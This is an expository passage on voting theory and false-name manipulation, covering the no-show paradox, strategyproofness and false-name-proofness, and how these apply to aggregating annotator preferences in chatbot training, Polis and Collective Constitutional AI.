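Of the 17 voting rules that Felsenthal surveys, 13 always elect a majority's first choice, including plurality, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. The exceptions are the Borda count, approval voting, range voting (which elects the option with the highest average grade) and majority judgment (which uses the median grade). These four are no safer against someone who can choose the added ballots freely. Under approval voting, n + 1 added voters who approve only X give it more votes than the n genuine voters can give any rival. Under range voting and majority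 judgment, X wins if n + 1 added voters give it the top grade and everything else the bottom one. Under Borda, n added voters can submit the reverse of each genuine ballot. A ballot and its reverse together give every option the same number of points, so all the options tie and one more ballot decides the election.

So n + 1 extra votes are enough under all 17 rules, though this is usually far more than needed. In the 70/30 example, n + 1 is 101, but six or 41 copies would be enough. n must count everyone else on the list, including a rival manufacturer's fakes. In the net neutrality consultation, the broadband campaign's comments outnumbered the genuine ones by about two to one, but they were not a majority once the student's fakes on the other side were counted.

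### When an extra vote backfires

So far every extra ballot has either helped its maker or made no difference, but under some rules an extra ballot can hurt its maker. Felsenthal's example is a runoff in which two voters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, one ranks them C, A, B, and three rank them C, B, A. A has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and B beats C by 5 to 4. If two more voters rank the options A, B, C, then B has the fewest first places and is eliminated instead. C then beats A by 7 to 4, so the two added votes change the winner from the new voters' second choice to their last.

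Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox, because the two would have done better by staying home. A rule satisfies participation if no voter does better by staying home than by voting honestly. Scoring rules such as plurality and Borda satisfy participation.

Many people want a rule to do something that scoring rules cannot. A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician, is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A Condorcet rule always elects this option if there is one. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* recalls an example of Hervé Moulin's with 17 voters:

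| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has more first places than A, and more first and second places combined, so B wins under every scoring rule that gives more points for higher places. A designer who insists on electing Condorcet winners has to give up scoring rules, and reinforcement with them.

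Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that no Condorcet rule satisfies participation when there are four or more options and at least 25 voters. Some do when there are three options or fewer. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a computer search to lower the number of voters to 12. They also showed that it can go no lower, because for four options and up to 11 voters the search produced a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation, written as a table with 1,204,215 entries.

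In *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, Holliday (2026) adapts an argument from earlier work that shows one way the trouble arises. Suppose a Condorcet rule elects X, even though Y beats X by a wide margin and Y's defeats are all narrower. If we then add voters who rank X first and Y second, each one strengthens Y against every option except X, so Y's narrow defeats become victories before its lead over X disappears. Y is then the Condorcet winner, and the rule must elect it. So at some point, adding one more voter who ranks X first makes X lose.

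Some Condorcet rules can't harm a newcomer in this way. Minimax, also called maximin, elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest, so it would never have chosen X over Y. Under minimax, an added voter can't make their first choice lose, but may still cause a lower choice to lose to an option they like even less. Brandt and colleagues describe an election with six voters and four options in which minimax needs a tie-break. If the tie-break elects A or B, adding a voter who ranks the options A, B, C, D makes C win. If it elects C or D, adding a voter with the reverse ranking makes B win.

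Holliday proves that no Condorcet rule can keep minimax's guarantee while also meeting two conditions: it never elects an option that loses to every other option head to head, and any option tied for first can become the sole winner with one more voter.

### Why the paradox is no defence

Someone who copies voters under a Condorcet rule or a runoff therefore runs some risk that the copies will backfire. The risk is a poor deterrent, mainly because the manufacturer can usually keep going. In the runoff above, it disappears after a few more copies of the A, B, C ballot:

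| Copies added | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | B wins |
| 1 | A and B tie for elimination |
| 2 to 4 | C wins |
| 5 | A and C tie in the final |
| 6 or more | A wins |

Adding three copies gives the manufacturer the worst possible outcome, but adding six gives the best. Condorcet rules may produce such paradoxes when there are few copies, but they must elect B once the copies outnumber its largest deficit. Each added voter who ranks B first improves B's margin against every rival by one, so at that point B is the Condorcet winner. In the 70/30 example, B trails A by 40, so 41 copies are enough under every Condorcet rule.

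Moulin's theorem also shows only that the paradox occurs for some set of ballots, which may not be the one a manufacturer faces. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) reports that earlier work found the paradox to be rare in real elections. The paper also proves that Condorcet rules avoid it when opinion is one-dimensional in a certain sense, for example when voters and options lie on a line and everyone prefers nearer options to farther ones. In that setting, there is always an option that no other option beats. If B wins, newcomers who prefer B to A only widen B's lead over A, so they cannot make A win.

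Instant runoff does much worse in the same setting. Mohsin placed five options at random on a line 100,000 times, with voters spread evenly along it, and looked for one form of the no-show paradox, in which voters at the far left get a better result by abstaining. About 5% of the placements had the required kind of winner and runner-up, and in about 19% of those, or roughly 1% of all placements, the paradox was certain to occur. This counts only one of several routes to the paradox. In further simulations, the paradox became much more likely as the number of options grew. An extremist who adds a few copies under instant runoff with many options therefore runs a real risk of getting a worse result, unless they know roughly how others voted and can run the count in advance.

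A manufacturer with that knowledge can exploit the paradox. In the nine-voter runoff, someone who wants C to win can add either two voters who rank C first or two who rank C last. In the second case, an investigator looking for suspicious support for C would find none. Participation is defined for honest voters, but a rule that fails it also gives someone casting dishonest votes an extra way to win.

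The harm also falls on people who haven't manufactured any voters, since Felsenthal's two latecomers could be real people who turned up to support A. A rule under which extra votes occasionally backfire gives much weaker protection than a false-name-proof rule, under which casting them never benefits the manipulator.

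## Can any voting rule be immune to duplicate voters?

Yes, but a rule that never gives anyone a reason to cast extra votes has to almost entirely ignore how many people hold each view. The proofs build on older work in which each voter has exactly one vote but may misreport their preferences.

### Rules that give no reason to lie

Under the Borda count, voters can get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. Suppose three voters rank four options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. A gets 13 points and B gets 12. If one of the two voters who prefer B instead submits the ranking B, C, D, A, then A drops to 11 points and B wins.

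A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain from a lie of this kind. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when voters may rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win under such a rule, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite of the options that can win.

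A designer can avoid the theorem by offering only two options, using a lottery, or limiting the vote to subjects on which people's preferences follow a simple pattern. But a rule that gives voters no reason to lie can still be vulnerable to duplicates. Majority rule between two options, for instance, is strategyproof, yet anyone who can vote twice gains an advantage.

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt an older result that helps to explain the gap. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it is equivalent to giving each participant their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on what everyone else reports. In a majority vote between A and B, a voter's menu contains both options if the others are evenly split, and only A if the others favour A by a wide margin. Voters gain nothing by lying, because their own reports don't affect their menus. But if a voter casts a second vote under another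 identity, the rule treats it as someone else's report, so it can change the voter's menu.

### Random dictatorship

A random dictatorship picks one voter by lottery and adopts that voter's favourite option. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if its owner wins the lottery, and then it decides the outcome. But in an electorate of n voters, a voter who uses k identities raises their chance of winning from 1/n to k/(n − 1 + k). If there are 100 voters, one who uses 100 identities raises their chance from 1% to just over 50%.

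In the previous section's example, 70 voters ranked A first and 30 ranked B first. Under plurality, the first 39 copies of a B supporter don't change the result, and the 41st makes B win. Under random dictatorship, 41 copies raise B's chance of winning from 30% to 50.4%. Each copy makes only a small difference, but even the first one helps B, so no lead for A is large enough to make a few copies useless.

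Ordinary chatbot training can work like a random dictatorship. With two answers and β equal to 1, the trained chatbot gave each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the votes, as a lottery among the annotators would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a more general version. They assume that an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in training and in use, and that annotators always pick the answer they prefer. If each annotator also contributes the same share of the comparisons on every question, training on the pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a random dictatorship, so annotators have no reason to lie.

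The result depends on the chatbot varying its answers in line with the votes. If the developer instead pushes it towards the highest-scoring of many answers, the Borda count determines that answer, and voters can again gain by burying a rival at the bottom of their rankings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and argues that platforms should choose their incentives, sampling and aggregation with manipulation in mind.

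Wojtowicz and colleagues' random dictatorship picks one participant by lottery to decide the outcome, and some participants can have a better chance of being picked than others. The rule is strategyproof whatever those chances are, provided that the designer fixes them before anyone reports their preferences. In pooled training, the chances depend on who enters the labelling pool, so a person can improve their chances by adding accounts.

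Random dictatorship can also be a poor compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it loses almost all the welfare that a better choice would have produced, because a large majority with a weak preference overrides a small group with a strong one. They found limited losses in the four sets of real choices they examined, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

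### The median

Some choices lie on a line, such as how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Preferences on a line are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Taking the median of the votes is then strategyproof.

Suppose three people vote for 2, 3 and 9, so the median is 3. The person who voted for 9 would like a higher result, but any vote above 3 leaves the median at 3 and any vote below 3 lowers it. Likewise, the person who voted for 2 cannot lower the median by changing their vote.

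But two extra accounts are enough to manipulate the median here, as they were with the three raters in the first section. If the person who votes 9 also votes 9 from both extra accounts, the votes become 2, 3, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 3 to 9.

### Reward learning that resists lies

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing reward-learning methods reward annotators for lying, including newer methods meant to serve people with diverse preferences. They then used the median to make a method that gives annotators little reason to lie.

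One of their examples has two annotators and two features, say brevity and humour. The first annotator values only brevity and the second only humour. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on humour. If both annotators report honestly, A's total utility is 1 and B's is 3/4, so a method that maximises the total picks A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as the second likes it, the two weights on humour cancel out. The totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, so the method picks B, and the first annotator's real utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A similar lie works against a method that tries to protect the worst-off annotator.

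Preventing such lies completely can greatly reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. The proof turns a learning method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose the method always follows one annotator, whose favourite answer is useless to everyone else. If that annotator's close second choice is everyone else's favourite, total utility is about 1 when it could have been about k.

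Their own method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's recorded choices most probable. The method works in four steps:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights on the features separately.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate.
3. It takes the median weight on each feature, considering every combination of weights within those margins.
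4. It trains the AI system to do as well as possible under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating people's weights can let an annotator gain slightly by lying. If each annotator makes n comparisons and there are d features, this gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so making four times as many comparisons roughly halves the bound. The bound also depends on how well the annotator's comparisons cover the things the system might do.

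The guarantee limits the welfare shortfall, relative to the best possible system, to at most the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Adding annotators (k) shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of annotators grows tenfold, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons (n) to keep the second term from growing.

This guarantee is compatible with the 1/k result because its assumptions rule out the worst case. It assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently and that the median weight on each feature is close to the average weight. The second assumption fails if, for example, most people mildly like jokes about illness and a minority finds them very hurtful.

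Neither guarantee covers added annotators. Suppose 60 annotators like humour and 40 dislike it, and the method has estimated their weights accurately. The median weight is positive, so the system learns to be funny. If someone registers 21 more annotators who dislike humour, 61 of the 121 weights are negative and the system learns to be serious. The theorem compares an annotator's honest data with their dishonest data while everyone else's data stay fixed. Fake annotators' data are part of what it holds fixed, so the theorem does not limit what someone can gain by adding them.

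The method does prevent an account from gaining influence by making more comparisons, as it could in pooled training, because each account supplies one set of weights to the median. Anyone who wants more influence has to obtain more accounts and make enough comparisons with each one to estimate its weights reliably.

### Two kinds of immunity to extra votes

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, distinguish two senses of false-name-proofness. A rule is false-name-proof in the weak sense if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes identical to their own, and in the strong sense if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes of any kind.

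The difference matters because the most useful extra vote is not always a copy. In the previous section's nine-voter runoff, two extra votes that ranked C last made C win. If a supporter of C cast them, the runoff would fail to be immune only in the strong sense.

False-name-proofness is not enough on its own, because a rule can discourage extra votes by making votes harmful. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a rule that keeps a default option unless a particular voter votes, and then chooses that voter's least favourite. Nobody can gain by repeating their own vote under this rule, but that voter is better off not voting. They therefore also require participation, which rules out this problem, known as the no-show paradox.

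Weak false-name-proofness and participation together make duplicates irrelevant. To prove this, let X be the winner when a voter, Ann, votes once, and let Y be the winner when a second voter with exactly Ann's ranking joins.

1. By false-name-proofness, Ann cannot gain from the copy, so she does not prefer Y to X.
2. By participation, the second voter cannot gain by staying away, so that voter does not prefer X to Y.
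3. Both have the same ranking, and it contains no ties. X and Y must therefore be the same option.

The same argument applies to every further copy, so the result can depend on which rankings appear among the ballots but not on how many times each appears. If 70 people rank the options A, B, C and 30 rank them B, C, A, the rule must choose the same winner as it would if one person held each ranking, or if a million people held the first and one person held the second.

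The proof holds whether or not the second voter is fake. Participation applies to the newcomer as a voter whose interests matter, while false-name-proofness applies to the newcomer as a fake identity Ann controls. A rule that cannot distinguish these cases must satisfy both conditions, so it must ignore a second supporter of Ann's view even if that supporter is real.

Anonymity follows too. Replacing a voter with someone who has the same ranking is equivalent to adding the newcomer and then removing the original voter. Neither step changes the result, because each time another voter has the same ranking as the person added or removed.

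### Why such a rule must favour an option

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that these two conditions are incompatible with neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all options alike. To see why, consider three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, their ballots become BCA, CAB and ABC, which are the same three ballots as before.

Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. Swapping the names of the two options leaves the same pile of ballots, so an anonymous rule must pick the same winner as before. A neutral rule must swap the winner along with the names. No single winner satisfies both requirements. The same construction works with any number of options, using one voter for each.

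Ordinary voting rules such as the Borda count need a tie-breaker, such as a coin toss or a fixed order of the options, only when there is an exact tie. A rule that ignores duplicate voters needs one much more often. If 98% of voters rank the options ABC, 1% BCA and 1% CAB, the rule must treat the three rankings as equally common. The designer must therefore either build in a preference for some option or let chance decide.

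### What survives without a lottery

The strong sense of false-name-proofness rules out much more. In 2013, as Bonifacio and Fioravanti report, Bu showed that it implies strategyproofness as well as anonymity. With participation, the link to strategyproofness has a simple explanation. A voter who is tempted to lie can do it in two stages:

1. Cast the false ballot as an extra vote, alongside the honest one. By strong false-name-proofness, this cannot help.
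2. Withdraw the honest ballot, so that only the false one remains. By participation, this cannot help either.

The voter gets the same result as from an ordinary lie, because the outcome of an anonymous rule does not depend on whose name is on the false ballot. The voter therefore cannot gain by lying.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, a strategyproof rule without a lottery must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship among two or more voters is not anonymous. So under these conditions, no rule without a lottery is both false-name-proof in the strong sense and consistent with participation.

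Bonifacio and Fioravanti go further in their introduction, stating that only constant rules, which choose the same option whatever the votes, qualify. That is too strong, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not exclude rules with two possible outcomes. One such rule, which keeps the default unless everyone prefers the alternative, also qualifies.

Duplicate votes don't help anyone if the default wins unless every voter prefers the alternative. A voter who prefers the default can secure it with one vote, so a second adds nothing. A voter who prefers the alternative needs everyone else to agree, and extra votes cannot remove anyone's objection. Voting honestly never hurts either voter, and neither has a reason to lie.

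With two possible outcomes, keeping the default unless everyone wants the alternative is also the only non-constant rule that meets the requirements. Because duplicates have no effect, the rule can depend only on whether each outcome has at least one supporter. If all the voters agree, a non-constant rule must give them what they want, or some voter would gain by lying or staying away. If they disagree, the rule must always choose the same outcome, which is the default. Adopting the alternative if at least one person wants it is the same rule with the labels "default" and "alternative" swapped.

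A second identity is worthless under this rule because a single voter can already block any change from the default. If a million people want to change a chatbot's behaviour and one does not, the behaviour stays the same. The protection also assumes that the manipulator already has a legitimate vote. An outsider who prefers the default needs only one fake account to block a change that every genuine stakeholder wants.

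A supermajority requirement would weaken the veto, but someone who created enough duplicate voters could then pass the change. These theorems also assume that extra votes are free. If each vote has a cost, rules that take the number of votes into account can do better.

### What a lottery can add

Lotteries let a designer keep neutrality, but the resulting rules make little use of the votes. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every neutral rule, with or without a lottery, that satisfies participation, anonymity and strong false-name-proofness. All of them have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a fair coin if even one voter disagrees with the rest.

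For any pair the rule draws, a million votes against one lead to a coin flip. Adding voters to the majority, real or manufactured, does not improve its chances. Random dictatorship is not in this family because each additional vote changes the odds.

The version that always draws a pair is the most responsive one available. Applied to the 70 voters with the ranking A, B, C and the 30 with the ranking B, C, A, it draws each of the three pairs with probability 1/3:

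| Pair drawn | Do all voters agree? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | No | Coin flip |
| A and C | No | Coin flip |
| B and C | Yes, all prefer B | B wins |

B wins half the time, A a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. A is the first choice of 70% of the voters but wins less often than B. C can win even though every voter prefers B to it.

Even an option that every voter ranks first can lose under this rule. If all the voters rank the options A, B, C, then A wins only when the rule draws a pair that includes A, which happens two times out of three. With m options, the unanimous favourite wins with probability 2/m, so a developer who used this rule to choose among 100 answers would train the chatbot towards the favourite only 2% of the time.

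The rules differ most clearly when A and B are the only options. The table gives the probability that A wins:

| Rule | 70 for A, 30 for B | 70 for A, 71 for B | 1,000,000 for A, 1 for B | 100 for A, 0 for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 49.6% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| Conitzer's most responsive rule | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Keep B unless all prefer A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

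The second column adds 41 copies of a B supporter to the voters in the first. The copies change the result under majority rule and the odds under random dictatorship, but have no effect under the other two rules. The drawback, shown in the third column, is that those two rules also give no extra weight to a million supporters of A.

### Choosing items from a list

Better rules are possible when voters' preferences are restricted. Suppose a group is choosing which principles to include in a chatbot's instructions, and can pick any combination. A voter's preferences are separable if adding a principle they like on its own makes any list better for that voter, and adding one they dislike on its own makes any list worse.

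Fioravanti and Jordi Massó worked out this case in 2024, as Bonifacio and Fioravanti recount. They looked for rules that are strategyproof, are false-name-proof and allow every combination to win. Under every such rule, each item needs either one vote or a unanimous vote to be included. The designer might include a ban on insults if anybody wants it, but a political commitment only if everybody does.

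A majority vote on each item would also be strategyproof, but it would reward duplicates. If an item needs only one vote, any voter can already force it in, and if it needs unanimity, any voter can already keep it out, so a second identity adds no power. Voting on each item this way improves on a single choice between a default and an alternative, because more than two combinations can win. But each item is still decided by the same kind of rule, in which one person can overrule everyone else.

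The rule stops working if the items interact. Bonifacio and Fioravanti imagine a hiring committee that admires both Professor Borda and Professor Condorcet but expects chaos if the department hires both. Suppose one member would most like to hire Borda alone, then Condorcet alone, then nobody, and least of all both. The other member votes for Condorcet alone. If one vote is enough to hire someone, the first member's honest vote for Borda gets both professors hired, which is that member's worst outcome. If hiring requires unanimity, the honest vote means that nobody is hired. In both cases, the first member would do better by staying home, because the department would then hire Condorcet alone.

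Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters may have any preferences over combinations of items, no voting rule can meet five conditions at once: false-name-proofness, participation, allowing every combination to win, treating all items alike, and using only each voter's favourite combination. A rule can meet all five if voters' preferences must be separable, but not if even one non-separable preference is also allowed.

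Chatbot training has a version of this exception. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a person's welfare is the sum of what they gain or lose on each question users ask. They prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each question by a separate vote between two answers, never makes an answer less likely when it gains support, and always follows a unanimous preference. One such rule gives a default answer to each question unless every annotator prefers the other. Extra votes cannot help anyone under that rule, for the same reason as before.

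However, the rule would leave a chatbot with its default answers to almost everything people disagree about. One of Wojtowicz and colleagues' datasets contains the choices of 2,387 people, and a group that large will rarely be unanimous about a contested answer. Whoever picks the defaults would then have more influence than all the annotators combined.

### Choosing a point on a line

The other well-known exception is single-peaked preferences, for which the median is strategyproof but vulnerable to duplicates. According to Bonifacio and Fioravanti, Todo and colleagues identified in 2011 which rules for these preferences are anonymous, false-name-proof in the strong sense, and efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

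The designer fixes a default point on the line. The rule then chooses the point closest to the default within the range from the lowest vote to the highest. If the default is in that range, it wins. If every vote is above the default, the lowest vote wins, and if every vote is below it, the highest vote wins.

With votes at 2, 3 and 9 and a default of 5, the result is 5 because the default lies between the lowest and highest votes. The result stays at 5 if the person at 9 adds a thousand more votes at 9 or 10, or if the person at 2 adds a thousand at 0. Extra votes can only widen the range, so they can never push the default out of it.

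The default can also lie outside the range of votes. If the votes are 2, 3 and 4, the result is 4. The people at 2 and 3 would prefer a lower result, but no vote they add can remove the vote at 4. Adding a vote above 4 would move the result closer to 5, which is worse for them.

The rule can also be described as the median of the n votes and n − 1 imaginary votes at the default. In the first example, the five numbers are 2, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and their median is 5. Each extra vote adds another imaginary vote. If the person at 9 adds two copies, the nine numbers are 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 9, and the median is still 5. The ordinary median includes no imaginary votes, which is why the same two copies moved it from 3 to 9.

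Voters who all fall on the same side of the default can choose any point on the line, so this rule responds to more than whether they agree. But only the lowest and highest votes affect the result. If 999 people vote for 2, the result is 2. One more vote at 9 moves it to 5, while the ordinary median would stay at 2. An outsider can therefore change the result substantially by creating that one voter, but would gain nothing by creating a second.

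## Can a rule count groups or distinct views instead of heads?

A rule can reduce the effect of numbers without ignoring them as thoroughly as the rules in the previous section do. It can consider only the worst-off stakeholder, count each group of like-minded people once, give less weight to people who resemble each other, or select a bargain from which everyone gains. Most of these approaches make copying stakeholders less rewarding, but a manufacturer can respond by creating stakeholders who aren't copies.

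### The worst-off stakeholder

Maximin chooses the policy under which the worst-off stakeholder does best. If uᵢ(x) is stakeholder i's utility from policy x, the rule picks the x with the highest value of

min over all i of uᵢ(x)

An exact copy has the same utility as the original under every policy, so adding any number of copies does not change the minimum utility.

A stakeholder with new preferences, however, can change which policy maximin picks. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a hundred genuine stakeholders all value policy A at 1 and policy X at 0.2. Maximin picks A. Someone then invents a single stakeholder who values A at 0 and X at 1. The lowest utility under A is now 0 and the lowest under X is 0.2, so X wins. If there are more policies, the invented stakeholder rates all of them except X at 0, and X still wins as long as every genuine stakeholder values it above 0. In the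 previous section's terms, maximin is false-name-proof in the weak sense but not in the strong sense.

The result is slightly weaker if the chatbot can vary its answers. If it follows X with probability q, each genuine stakeholder gets 1 − 0.8q and the fake gets q. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q ≈ 0.56, so one fake gets X more than half the time, whether it faces a hundred people or a million. The fake does even better if it values X at only 0.2 and A at 0. Nobody is then ever worse off than the fake, so the rule maximises the fake's utility by choosing X every time. A designer can prevent this by rescaling utilities so that everyone's favourite policy is worth 1.

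Checking that stakeholders are real doesn't solve the problem, because someone could create one being that really would be miserable under every policy except X.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to chatbots, with groups of annotators in place of individuals. The method has three stages:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for.
2. An algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its group's comparisons, and repeats until the groups settle.
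3. At each step of training, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the chatbot to raise it, with the usual penalty for drifting from the base policy.

The objective is to find the chatbot π that maximises

min over groups u of F_u(π) − β × drift(π)

where F_u is group u's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with contrasting tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority annotators rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on that model at 10:1 beat the original chatbot 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The maximin chatbot's corresponding win rates were 57.5% and 60%.

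Grouping also gives some protection against a lone fake, because the algorithm would place it in the genuine group it most resembles. A manufacturer needs enough fakes to form a separate group. Since the number of groups is fixed, a group of fakes could also force two genuine groups to share a reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments included no fakes, so they don't show how many a manufacturer would need.

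*MPO* (2025) shows that maximin amounts to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weight on whichever group is doing worst. Someone manufacturing stakeholders therefore needs a group that is hard to satisfy, rather than the large group they would need under pooled training.

### One voice per group

Polis is an open-source platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add statements of their own. Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it finds groups. The software drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, places the rest on a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five groups. It then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates:

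score = P₁ × P₂ × … , where P_g = (1 + agree votes in group g) / (2 + all votes in group g)

The extra 1 and 2 set the rate at one half for a group that hasn't voted yet. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 10% of another scores about 0.09. One supported by 60% of each scores about 0.36, even if the first group is far larger than the second.

Suppose there are two groups, of 700 and 300 people, and 80% of each agree with a statement. Someone who opposes it adds 100 fakes, who all vote against it. The effect depends on where the software puts them:

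| Where the 100 fakes end up | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No fakes | 0.64 |
| In the group of 700 | 0.56 |
| In the group of 300 | 0.48 |
| In a third group of their own | 0.006 |

In a simple count, the fakes would lower support from 80% to 73%. They can join a genuine group by copying its votes on other statements, and they lower the score more if they join the smaller group. But they lower it most by looking like a separate minority. Even five fakes in a group of their own would cut the score to 0.09.

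*Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the metric is designed so that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group unanimously supports it. This protects minorities from large majorities equally well whether the minorities are real or manufactured.

When statements compete for a limited number of places, a veto against one can also promote another. Suppose 95% of each of the two genuine groups supports one statement and 30% of each supports another. The statements score about 0.90 and 0.09. If a third group of 100 fakes rejects the popular statement and accepts the unpopular one, the scores become 0.009 and 0.089, which puts the unpopular statement far ahead.

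Scoring a statement by its lowest agreement rate across groups, instead of the product of those rates, doesn't protect against invented groups, because one that unanimously rejects the statement would bring its lowest rate to about zero. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses this score, which is maximin applied to groups, and finds that it closely tracks the product on Polis data.

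Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, have used the Polis score to train a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 US adults what principles an AI should follow and had 275 statements after moderation. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, a cut-off of about 0.72, and trained a model to follow them. Polis had found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and the score gave them equal influence.

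The highest score was 0.96 and the lowest 0.04. If 30 fakes had formed a third group and all voted against the top statement, its score would have fallen to 0.96 × 1/32 = 0.03, below the original lowest score. But the fakes would first have had to get into the sample. The researchers recruited through a survey company to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, so the main protection was the recruitment, not the formula. They also merged similar statements by hand so that no idea gained weight by repetition, but the formula has no equivalent correction for similar people.

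It is unclear how easily fakes could get a group of their own. The map keeps only the two directions in which voters differ most, so a small bloc that differs in some third way may end up in a genuine group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether the standard grouping method suits deliberation and points to "fair clustering" methods that aim to represent participants' attitudes fairly. A guarantee of fair representation would presumably cover a bloc of fakes too.

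The effect of fakes may also be hard to trace afterwards. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the groups the software reports cannot be reproduced from the votes, because each new grouping starts from the previous one. So if an investigator removes suspected fakes and reruns the analysis, any change in the groups may have another cause. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations he collected over concerns about vote integrity. He recommends that organisers clean the data and do their own analysis once voting closes.

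### Influence in proportion to size

A designer can avoid giving tiny groups a veto by making each group's influence proportional to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots. A group is everyone with the same favourite answer, and the chatbot should give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people rank an answer first, but they do set a limit. If 70% prefer B to A, at most 30% can have A as their favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore take each answer's worst head-to-head result, u, and give the answer with probability

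π(i) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … )

In the earlier example, 70 voters rank the options A, B, C and 30 rank them B, C, A. The worst head-to-head results are 70% for A, 30% for B and 0% for C, so the chatbot gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. A random dictatorship would do the same here, but the match is only approximate when there are three or more serious contenders.

Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For the 30 supporters of B, the limit is 65%. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a single group that misreported gained 6 percentage points on average under standard reward learning and less than 0.1 points under a version of Kim and colleagues' method.

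But the limit assumes that w is fixed, and manufacturing voters changes w. Adding 600 copies of a B supporter raises B's probability to 90%, well above the limit on what the original 30 could achieve by lying.

The group rules therefore have opposite weaknesses:

| Rule | A group doubles in size | Someone invents a small group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin over groups | No change | It can force any policy that the others can tolerate |
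| Polis score | Almost no change | It has a near-veto |
| Population-proportional alignment | Its influence grows with its share | It gets roughly its share |

The first column of results assumes that the new members vote like the old ones and that the software still finds the same groups.

### Discounting people who resemble each other

A rule can also keep individuals but give less weight to those who are alike. Statisticians make a similar adjustment when survey answers are not independent, for example when several come from one household. If r is the average correlation between two respondents, then n respondents are worth

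n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula compares how much an average would vary by chance. For n independent answers with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. With correlation r it is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for n_eff independent answers. When r is 1, all n respondents count as one, so exact copies add nothing. When r is 0, everyone counts in full.

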